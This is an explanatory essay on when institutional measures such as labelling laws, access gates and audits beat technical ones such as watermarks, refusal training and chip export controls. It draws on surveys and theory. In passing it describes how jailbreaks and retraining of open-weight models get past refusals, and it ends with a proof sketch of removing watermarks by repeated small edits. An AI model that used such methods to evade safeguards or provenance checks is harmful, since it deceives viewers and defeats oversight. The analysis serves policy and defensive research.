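# When institutional fixes beat technical fixes for the same AI risk

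## What counts as a technical fix, an institutional fix and the same risk

People can reduce a risk from artificial intelligence with a technical fix, which changes the AI system, or an institutional fix, which changes the rules around it. For example, an AI-generated photograph might show a politician accepting a bribe. The company whose software made the picture can hide a signal in the pixels, called a watermark, that lets anyone with the right detector identify the picture as synthetic. A legislature can also pass a law requiring anyone who publishes such a picture to label it. Both measures aim at the same deception but can fail in different ways, since a forger can remove the watermark or ignore the law.

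The watermark is a technical fix, meaning a change to an AI system or its outputs that aims to reduce a risk regardless of who uses the system. The labelling law is an institutional fix, meaning a rule, duty, penalty, licence or access check that a state, company or profession imposes to reduce a risk. A developer's policy of selling a model only to vetted customers is therefore institutional, even if software does the vetting. Asking whether the protection depends on who uses the system settles most borderline cases. A filter that blocks a question about nerve agents for every user is technical, but a check that lets only licensed chemists ask it is institutional, because the protection depends on someone's decision about who qualifies.

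### Weinberg's technological fix

The distinction is older than modern AI. Weinberg (1966), a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* how far engineers could get around social problems by turning them into technical ones. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, credits him with coining the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg called the alternative "social engineering", by which he meant the legal, moral, educational and organisational devices that change what people have reason to do. Today the phrase usually means tricking people into revealing their passwords.

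Weinberg favoured technological fixes largely because they require fewer decisions. A social problem exists because many people behave harmfully, so a reformer has to change many minds, while an engineering programme needs only a few people to agree. An intrauterine device, for example, mostly depends on a woman's motivation once, rather than every day as the contraceptive pill does. Weinberg also cited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who had observed that safer cars would cut traffic deaths faster, and probably more surely, than a campaign to teach careful driving.

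In that example, Weinberg compared the safer car with a weak alternative, a driving campaign that has to change millions of people. He did not compare it with a law that binds car makers, which has to change only a few companies. The omission matters for AI because a small number of models now underpin applications that reach billions of users, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A duty on the developers of those models also needs few decisions, so it shares the advantage that Weinberg saw in engineering.

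He also acknowledged the idea's limits more openly than its reputation suggests. He wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. His example was the uneasy peace imposed by the hydrogen bomb. He granted his critics' point that "to put a technological fix into effect requires a positive social action", and agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could buy time. Historians have been harsher. Johnston quotes Thomas Hughes's verdict that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". This is a reason to be suspicious of technical fixes in general, but Hughes drew it from case studies that historians had chosen in retrospect, so it is a poor guide to how often such fixes fail.

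### How the four main fixes work

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a generator adds as it produces content. In images the pattern is in the pixels, in sound it is in the waveform, and in text it is a slight bias in the choice of words. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time and usually has several plausible candidates for the next. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the candidates at each step into favoured and disfavoured halves, and the software tilts the choice towards the favoured half, too slightly for readers to notice. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. Unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them, and a count of 130 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 passages. Paraphrasing the text weakens the pattern, and editing an image can do the same, though how much varies greatly between schemes.

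Provenance metadata is a signed record that travels with a file and describes how it was made. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard records where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was used. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and signs the whole record with a private key. Viewing software uses the matching public key to confirm that the record is genuine and the file is unchanged.

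This exposes tampering but does not stop people from removing the metadata altogether, as C2PA acknowledges. The standard therefore also allows a "soft binding", a watermark or fingerprint that software can use to find a copy of the lost metadata online. Adding credentials is optional, so a file without them may be authentic. Credentials also don't establish that the content is true, since a photograph of a staged scene can carry a valid signature.

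Refusal training makes a language model more likely to decline harmful requests. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. If raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also attack their own models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past the training, and train the models again on the attacks that worked. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. Training doesn't guarantee refusals, so developers add other safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that look for suspicious use. These measures don't constrain someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run and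 retrain, because that person can switch off the filters and train the refusals away.

Compute access controls limit who can obtain or use the specialised chips that AI needs. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and so does running it for many users. Only a few companies design and manufacture the best ones, and chips are physical objects that have to cross borders and sit in buildings, so a government can require a licence from anyone who wants to export, buy or rent them. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. Officials consider the chip's performance, the buyer and the destination, then grant or refuse the application. Such a control works the same way whether or not the buyer cares about safety, but officials need to know where the chips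 end up, and smugglers take advantage when they don't.

### Rivals, mandates and gates

Two fixes are rivals when either would work without the other. Weinberg gave the example of water in Southern California, where planners could press people to use less or engineers could desalinate seawater. In AI, a developer can remove nude images from an image generator's training data, which makes the generator worse at producing sexual deepfakes, and a parliament can make it a crime to produce them. A country could choose either fix or both.

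A mandate is different because the law requires the technical fix. Despite its name, labelling law mostly consists of such mandates. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) separates marking, which embeds a detectable signal in the content, from labelling, which puts a visible notice in front of the viewer. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide generative systems must mark the outputs, and organisations that use those systems must label deepfakes. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt private individuals from the labelling duty, even when they post deepfakes on social media. The company that supplied the software still has to mark the file. If a hobbyist posts the picture of the bribed politician, the Act doesn't require the hobbyist to label it, and the remaining protection is the compulsory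 watermark or metadata.

The choice is often between a technical fix that companies adopt voluntarily and the same fix required by law. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was joining the Content Credentials standard and adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to its images. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, the measures cover only OpenAI's own products. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for the same combination. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reads it as calling for an imperceptible watermark plus signed metadata, and thinks only Content Credentials currently qualify as the metadata.

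The technical and institutional fixes use the same engineering. The law binds companies that would not have acted voluntarily, requires them to make a detector available, and exposes them to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). It cannot make the technique itself stronger. The European Commission expects marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, with some allowance for cost, and IPTC observes that no existing technique meets all four criteria.

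The remaining relation is a gate, where a rule determines who gets a system without the usual safeguards. Gates exist because the same answer can help both a defender and an attacker. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats, which either a health official or a terrorist could have reason to ask. Refusal training has to treat them alike unless the developer can tell them apart some other way. With a gate, the developer can give the public a model that refuses and give vetted researchers one that answers. Under its safety framework, the South Korean company Naver plans a simpler rule that admits only authorised users for some uses of a system in which it has identified a risk. Gates depend on technical fixes more than they seem to, because outsiders who can jailbreak the public model don't need to pass the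 vetting.

### The same harm, the same actor, the same stage

Two fixes can be compared only if they address the same risk, which means the same harm, the same actor (the person or organisation whose conduct would cause the harm) and the same stage between building a system and somebody getting hurt. Stage is the easiest to overlook. If an inspector stops half of all illegal chip shipments and a model refuses half of all harmful requests, the two rates cannot be compared directly, because one blocked shipment may prevent millions of requests, including harmless ones, or none if the buyer finds another supplier.

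Watermarks and labelling duties meet this test fairly well. They address the same deception, and both cover an advertiser, though only the watermark applies to the hobbyist. The software adds the watermark when it generates the image, and whoever publishes the image adds the label at that point, but both take effect when a viewer looks at the picture.

Refusal training and chip export controls match only in part, although arguments about AI safety often set them side by side.

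| | Refusal training | Chip export controls | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes | A rival state's military use of AI, and misuse that needs a lot of computing power | Large AI-assisted attacks |
| Actor | Anyone who sends requests to a safeguarded model | States and companies that acquire chips in bulk | Organisations that could go either way |
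| Stage | When someone uses the model | Before anyone trains a model or runs it at scale | None |

Suppose the harm is an AI-assisted cyberattack. A lone criminal with a subscription to a commercial chatbot faces refusals but not export controls. A foreign intelligence agency faces export controls but not refusals if it trains its own model or runs an open-weight one with the refusals removed. A third kind of actor is a group that wants a strong model but lacks the chips to run one. If export controls keep it from buying chips, it has to use somebody else's model, and that model's refusals matter to it only in that case. The two fixes reinforce each other for this group, but they hardly interact for most other actors. Evidence that one fix is weak, such as easy jailbreaks or chip smuggling, is therefore not by itself an argument for the other.

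### Measuring robustness

Robustness is how much of its protection a fix keeps when people try to defeat it, neglect it or get around it, and as technology changes. This is broader than the European Commission's legal usage, which covers whether marking and detection remain accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks, but not whether a company installs a mark at all. Four measures cover the broader definition.

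Cost to defeat is the time, money and skill needed to get past the fix. For metadata it can be close to nothing, because a screenshot makes a new file without the old record. For a law it is what it takes to evade detection or, for those who break the law without hiding it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A €15 million fine with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enforcement has an expected cost of €15,000.

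Coverage is the share of relevant systems, users or transactions that a fix reaches. The trade publication PPC Land reported that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, but nobody can calculate its coverage without a count of all the AI images and videos in the world. The public checking tool that Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes finds marks from Google and partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, so an item with no detected mark could still have come from any other generator. Similarly, not everyone bound by a law complies with it. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 organisations that had signed the code of practice by the end of July, but these organisations have only promised to mark or label their outputs, and only an inspection of the outputs can show whether they do.

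Displacement happens when a blocked user moves to another provider, tool or country where the fix does not apply. It can affect both technical and institutional fixes. A person refused by one chatbot can try another, and Bengio and colleagues list the relocation of firms to places with looser rules among the standing problems of AI governance. A rule's scope can also leave room for displacement. The EU's marking duty covers open-source AI systems, but the European Commission does not extend it to someone who publishes only a free and open-source component, such as a model, for others to build into a system. Displacement can cancel gains on the other measures, since a provider that makes its safeguards very hard to defeat may mostly be sending determined users elsewhere.

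Decay is the loss of protection over time, which Weinberg had in mind when he called technological fixes metastable. Refusal training decays as attackers find new jailbreaks, and developers can renew it by training again. Safeguards may have become harder to defeat in recent years. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on them has fallen, though it remains relatively high. Rules decay too, especially when legislators write a number into them. Some regulations apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and developers have since learned to make models more capable by using more computing power when the models answer, which the threshold does not count. The EU's marking duty may decay more slowly because it specifies no technique and requires providers to keep up with the state of the art.

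All four measures bear on how much a fix protects. The protection a fix adds to existing safeguards matters more to the decision to adopt it than its total protection does. Developers already layer safeguards, so a new fix is seldom the only one. Suppose refusal training stops 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and an identity check would stop 50 of the 100 on its own. If the two fail independently, the check catches 5 of the 10 requests that get past refusal training. In general, if one fix stops a share *a* and another would independently stop a share *b*, the second adds *b*(1 − *a*).

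Real fixes are rarely independent. If the ten successful requests come from skilled people who can also fake an identity, the check adds almost nothing. If they come from teenagers who copied a jailbreak from a forum and would never give their real names, the check might stop nearly all of them. The check's total is 50 in both cases, so that number is little help in deciding whether to introduce the check.

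The same reasoning applies to mandates. A marking law adds the whole effect of the mark if a company would not otherwise have marked its images, but little beyond a guarantee that the company will not stop if it would have marked them anyway. It is hard to tell which companies would have acted without a law. OpenAI announced its marks less than three months before the EU duty took effect, and Google launched SynthID in 2023, five weeks after several technology companies made pledges on provenance at the White House, as PPC Land recounts. Either company may have acted with regulation in mind. If so, simply comparing marking rates just before and just after August 2026 would understate the law's effect.

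## What advocates on each side argue, and what experts say when surveyed

Nearly everyone in this debate wants both institutional and technical fixes, but they disagree about which to rely on more, and so about where companies and governments should put their effort. Those who favour institutions mostly argue that a technical fix doesn't address everything that matters, such as the intentions of whoever controls the system, while those who favour technical fixes mostly point to their reach and speed. Both cases rest partly on factual claims that could be checked, but few people have checked them.

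### Harm that depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a much-discussed essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on the model for safety. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The criminal asks a language model for a message telling an employee that a deadline is close and that the attached document needs attention. Only the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model, is malicious. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by also stopping it from writing ordinary office emails.

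The argument is that whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it. A model has only the request to go on, and an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose. So a model that refuses often enough to prevent the harm will also refuse many innocent requests. This argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might eventually fix. A phisher doesn't need one, and neither does a propagandist, who can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

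McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the context where it will be used, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Work on the safety of large language models typically deals with issues that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

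The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support this. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They originally listed nude images made without the subject's consent as another exception, then corrected themselves when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nudes anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor call that "a worthwhile tradeoff", since people lose much less from a ban on AI nudes than from a ban on AI emails.

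With that concession, the dispute is over how many innocent requests a developer would have to refuse to stop one harmful request, for any given harm, and how much damage those refusals would do. A developer could estimate this for phishing by checking how many requests from accounts it had banned for phishing looked different from an office worker's. Narayanan and Kapoor expected judging a whole account to be much easier than judging a single request, because an analyst can look through hundreds of queries and sometimes at the attack itself. They also noted that developers published too little for outsiders to tell how well such monitoring worked.

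People who favour institutional fixes sometimes cite the essay, which only partly supports them. Against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which are technical fixes outside the model. They also want some institutional fixes, including independent testers and a duty on anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Their argument shows that fixes inside the model are weak against harms that look innocent at the time of the request. A regulator who saw only the email would do no better than the model. The police may see the attachment and the victim's empty bank account, but only after the harm has happened.

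### Technology that does what its users want

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, calls AI safety a "neverending institutional challenge" in a 2025 essay. He describes alignment as getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals and intentions. Even if this work succeeded, he argues, it could make AI safe only if no catastrophe came from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubts that either condition will hold. Transformative technologies have consistently spread once developed, so he thinks some of the people who control advanced AI will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless.

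He compares AI to nuclear technology, where he considers the equivalent of alignment virtually solved. Reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when the people who control them want that. The remaining danger is war, and making the weapons more reliable will not remove it.

Casper's argument works well for an AI agent that breaks into computer networks and does exactly what its operator intends. A hospital's security team can use the agent to find weaknesses before criminals do, but an extortion gang can use it to attack the hospital, and then its obedience makes it dangerous. Casper adds that progress on alignment can increase the danger by making misuse more effective and hastening the arrival of more powerful systems. But his argument is about alignment with the operator. A developer can also train a model to refuse extortion whatever the operator wants,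 and that technical fix hinders the gang unless the gang runs an open-weight model and removes the refusals.

On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety researchers, one commenter replied to Casper's essay by comparing alignment research with the invention of high-containment laboratories. The commenter argued that better precautions are worth inventing even though some scientists still study dangerous viruses without adequate ones, and that other people have to persuade or compel laboratories to use them. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, but said the leading companies focus on alignment more than its usefulness warrants.

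In the same exchange he wrote that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. His argument depends more on this claim than on the nuclear comparison. If the claim is false, AI is like a nuclear industry whose reactors still explode and which needs better engineering. The claim is also empirical, and every case in which a competent developer loses control of a system it was trying to contain is evidence against it.

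Another commenter thought the institutional problem would not last. The commenter expected AI systems much more capable than people to transform institutions within a few decades and to solve most coordination problems simply by being smarter. On this view, the important question is whether those systems share human preferences, and that question is largely technical. Casper does not expect AI to become powerful enough for ordinary institutions to lose control. Nobody can settle this disagreement in advance, and neither forecast is much help to a government that has to choose a policy now.

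Casper also thinks there is very little chance that a catastrophe would start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. Investigators could test this on serious AI incidents that fall short of catastrophe by recording whether each operator was following accepted practice. If most were not, and the practice they neglected was a technical one, there would be a strong case for making that practice compulsory. That would not show that the practice mattered less than the rule requiring it.

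### Competition and the cost of safety

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, machine-learning researcher David Krueger argues that safety is expensive, so companies might neglect even a technical fix that works. People may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI system left to itself can act in milliseconds. A company that keeps people in charge of each decision therefore falls behind one that doesn't. The cautious company bears the whole loss, but most of the benefit goes to others.

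To show how far these incentives can diverge, Krueger imagines a developer who could earn $1 billion from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. If the developer values their own life at $10 million, the risk to it costs them $10, far less than they stand to gain. For the rest of the world, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives. Krueger says he would like to think he would decline, but that if many people can make this choice, some will accept.

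He also argues that partial progress on alignment can make matters worse, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Suppose customers have a million tasks for an AI agent. If it would fail at half of them, nobody uses it and it does no harm. If it improves until it fails once in a thousand tasks, customers may hand over the whole million, and it fails 1,000 times. The expected number of failures drops to one only when the agent fails once in a million tasks. Harm rises before it falls because people start to rely on the system before it fails rarely enough. Competition encourages companies to release systems at this stage.

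Further technical progress would not settle who benefits from AI. Systems that faithfully served their users would help people exploit every loophole in laws written for slower minds, while systems that served their developers would give a few companies enormous power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic incentive problem, in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety directly loses ground to competitors while society gets the benefit.

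The usual reply is that safety pays for itself, because customers prefer systems that follow instructions. Krueger answers that this leaves out the cost of assurance, which means finding out whether a system is safe. Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, but they can't see how carefully the developer tested it for rare disasters.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether competition discourages spending on safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the safety policies of 12 developers on risk governance, which includes who can halt a release and who audits that decision. The median score was 20%, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero for internal audit. Krueger would predict such low scores. But the scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, and shared competitive pressure cannot by itself explain a sevenfold difference.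 FAR.AI also found a gap between developers in its laboratory tests. The paper's grades cover only published policies, and a company may do more or less than it has published.

If Krueger is right, companies will drop voluntary technical fixes whenever they become expensive, and a rule that binds every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being careful. Such a rule would have to apply across borders, because AI companies compete internationally, but Saeri and colleagues observe that most current legislation works within countries. Krueger compares AI with climate change, which he says has had no adequate response despite about 40 years of scientific agreement. That comparison is awkward for his side, since the rules and treaties that failed to stop climate change were institutional fixes.

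### The case for technical fixes first

A model can refuse a harmful request at any hour, even from an unknown user, without a complaint, an inspector or a court. Saeri and colleagues argue that because one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, better filters or security for that model can in principle reduce many risks at once. They think businesses and individuals further downstream would respond to the most severe harms too late or on too small a scale.

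Technical fixes also work wherever the product is used. A commercial chatbot that refuses to write ransomware will still refuse in a country without any AI law. Someone who favours institutional fixes can reply that the same user can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, also without breaking any AI law. A technical fix covers only the products that contain it, and someone has to decide to add and maintain it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that developers often apply safeguards inconsistently and that sophisticated actors can get around them. Rules can help make developers' use of safeguards more consistent. Researchers have no good figure for the share of harmful use that passes through systems with technical fixes, which they would need to judge how much the reach of those fixes is worth.

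Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that legal categories fail to keep up with what AI can do. For example, software can now analyse commercially available data about a whole population, which may fall outside the legal definition of surveillance. He is particularly critical of a proposal for licensed organisations to verify whether AI systems meet safety goals set by governments. AI companies would pay their own verifiers, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and the verifiers would still depend on legal categories that may not fit the technology. Stout argues that security scales through distribution rather than centralised control, and would prefer defensive AI to spread widely, so that every firm and eventually every person has a system that detects attacks.

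Suppose criminals obtain a model that finds flaws in hospital software. A large hospital may have a defensive model and staff to act on its warnings, but a rural clinic may have neither. Requiring the software's maker to repair known flaws would protect the clinic with little effort on the clinic's part. Stout's approach depends on defenders, including those with the least money, adopting AI about as quickly as attackers do. Researchers could check this by measuring adoption rates and how long organisations take to repair flaws. Despite his title, Stout supports some rules. He wants clear, enforceable bans on specific kinds of misuse, and thinks identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities deserve consideration.

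Other advocates expect more from research on the models themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that researchers could succeed at interpretability, meaning understanding how AI systems work internally, before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) proposes hard limits on what a model can do, even under attack. Developers would impose these limits through the training data, the model's internal workings and filters after release. The paper recommends combining these layers because each has characteristic failures when used alone. The institutional reply to Amodei is that a scan is useful only if whoever sees a bad result has the authority and the incentive to stop the release. His argument also depends on a forecast about timing that researchers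 can track but not yet confirm.

The argument from enforcement is harder to answer, because a government that forbids models from helping to make weapons needs a test of whether a given model does. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), an alignment researcher writes that better detection of misalignment could "provide the foundation for regulation". Auditors inside companies face the same difficulty. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an auditor who examines only committees and decision procedures cannot tell whether the company's classifiers work. One who examines only the technical controls may learn that the company would detect a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed or whether anyone would delay a release because of them.

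This dependence means that some technical research is valuable because it lets people enforce rules, not that technical fixes are better than rules. Someone who doubts that refusal training will ever be reliable still has a reason to fund research on measuring how unreliable it is.

### What surveyed experts prefer

Several groups of researchers have asked experts which measures would work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists, of whom 76 completed the survey. Respondents said whether they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They answered in 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the results are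 now mainly of historical interest.

Incident reporting had the most support, with 70% to 91% of respondents agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for independent audits, and 51% to 84% for input and output filters. Filtering was the only technical fix among the eight priority measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended.

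There are two reasons to doubt that this result shows institutional fixes are better. First, only about six of the 27 measures were technical fixes, so a random choice of eight would include at most one of them about 40% of the time. Second, and more important, Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the law already required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Rules usually fail because people evade them or nobody enforces them, and the instructions largely removed that possibility. Technical fixes also benefit from careful execution, but a skilled attacker can still defeat a well-made filter. The survey therefore measured what experts thought each measure could achieve under favourable conditions, which helped rules more than technical fixes.

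Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may have led respondents to overestimate how well the measures would work in practice. People from industry, who might have known most about implementing them, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied.

Before the main survey, 15 people at a June 2024 conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI rated a longer list of 37 measures. They gave their lowest ratings to watermarks and other identifiers of AI-generated content, restrictions on deepfakes, a requirement that two people approve critical decisions, bans or limits on users who had misused a model, and ethics reviews. The lowest-rated measures thus included both technical and institutional fixes, often because participants saw an easy way around them. One wrote that people who misuse AI could turn to open-source alternatives that add no watermark. Another wrote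 about bans, "Too easy to open new accounts". The sample is tiny, and the question was about risks to society as a whole. A watermark that does almost nothing to reduce those risks could still help a newspaper check a photograph.

The attention a measure receives is also a poor guide to its value. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies the measures proposed in 13 documents. Testing and auditing was the most common category, with 127 entries (15%), while model alignment was among the least common. Many technical researchers would rank alignment much higher. The counts depend on which documents the compilers chose, and they warn that the counts don't necessarily reflect importance or rates of adoption.

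Saeri and colleagues ran a larger and more recent survey, with 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. In each round, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw other people's answers and could revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and another for a future in which companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

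Participants on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no additional measures were taken. With pragmatic efforts, five risks remained above 10%. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for harm from competition between developers or states fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. So respondents thought pragmatic efforts could ease the competitive pressure Krueger describes. They were less hopeful about the concentration of power, where the estimate fell only from 18% to 11%. One participant wrote that its dynamics would be "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

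None of this separates technical from institutional fixes. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the pragmatic efforts vague because they feared that details would anchor the answers, so one expert may have imagined better filters and another an international treaty. For nearly every risk, experts rated both the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly responsible for addressing it. They rated the users and members of the public who were most exposed as moderately responsible at most.

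### Two research fields that seldom meet

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that specialists in technical and institutional fixes rarely test each other's claims. If they did so regularly, their published work might be more useful than a survey. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half on AI safety. The ethics papers deal largely with fairness, accountability and social effects, and the safety papers with the technical properties of models. This split only roughly matches the one between institutional and technical fixes, since safety researchers also write about governance and ethics researchers also build tools.

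A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the ideas of both. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 32 mainly attacked the other side. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final agreement is not fully independent. But the broad result doesn't depend on fine judgements, because 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

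The gap is especially wide on robustness. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with technical robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 papers that seriously combined the two fields did. Researchers who measure how easily attackers defeat a safeguard therefore seldom study whether a company will install it or a regulator will check.

Between 63% and 74% of the papers that engaged with the other field, depending on how they engaged, discussed the idea that technical protection is conditional and not sufficient. Both fields also qualified or disputed this idea more often than any other, because they disagree about what the conditions are. For example, some methods that make a language model less toxic also bias it against marginalised groups, so a developer who fixes one problem may worsen another. Papers on competition largely agreed that it undermines precautions, but disagreed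 about whether developers and states could make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate. These findings describe fewer than 5% of the papers, written by people with an unusual interest in the other field, so they don't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

### How well expert predictions hold up

One survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked about both a technical and an institutional fix for the same risk. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to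 synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The two measures together would thus remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate does not separate the effect of each measure and, like Uuk and colleagues' survey, assumes that the measures are in place. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that in the United States model safeguards are mostly voluntary and DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market.

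Later events have allowed a rare check on forecasts of this kind. Most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about practical work. In a randomised trial, novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. As reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (2026), these were the shares who completed all three:

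| | Internet only | Internet and language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the hard part of making a bioweapon is the laboratory work, at least for the models in the trial. The virologists knew the work best, but their predictions were furthest from the actual success rates, which shows that expertise in a subject does not guarantee good predictions about how AI will affect it.

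Expert estimates of robustness deserve similar caution, particularly when they are given as percentages. The laboratory trial had fixed tasks and a known group of participants, so its forecasters had far more to go on than anyone predicting how criminals will respond to a law that does not yet exist. Experts' reasons are often more useful than their numbers. The conference participant who thought banned users would open new accounts identified a specific way the measure could fail, and a developer can find out how often this happens by tracing the users it has banned.

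## What theory predicts about when each kind of fix fails

Researchers have derived, from stated assumptions, how some fixes fail. For example, computer scientists have proved that a patient attacker can remove any watermark, and economists have derived the conditions under which a fine deters an offence. These results are easier to dispute than expert opinion because anyone who doubts a conclusion can look for a false assumption.

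### Why a patient attacker can remove any watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes strong watermarks from weak ones. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as light editing. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible, even against an attacker who knows neither the secret key nor which scheme the developer uses.

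The proof starts from the fact that the attacker doesn't have to preserve the original text. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay can use any version that would get the same grade, even if it says something different.

One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed essay is at least as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the watermarked model itself, since judging an essay should be no harder than writing one. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, if repeated often enough, can turn any good essay into any other. For example, the attacker can delete a few words and have a small open model fill the gap.

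The attacker repeats these two operations, making a small change and keeping it only if the essay is still as good. This works like shuffling a deck of cards, where after enough shuffles the order no longer depends on how the deck started. Mathematicians call this mixing. Since the attacker's changes don't depend on the secret key, the final essay is close to a random draw from all the good essays, and the key doesn't help the detector identify it.

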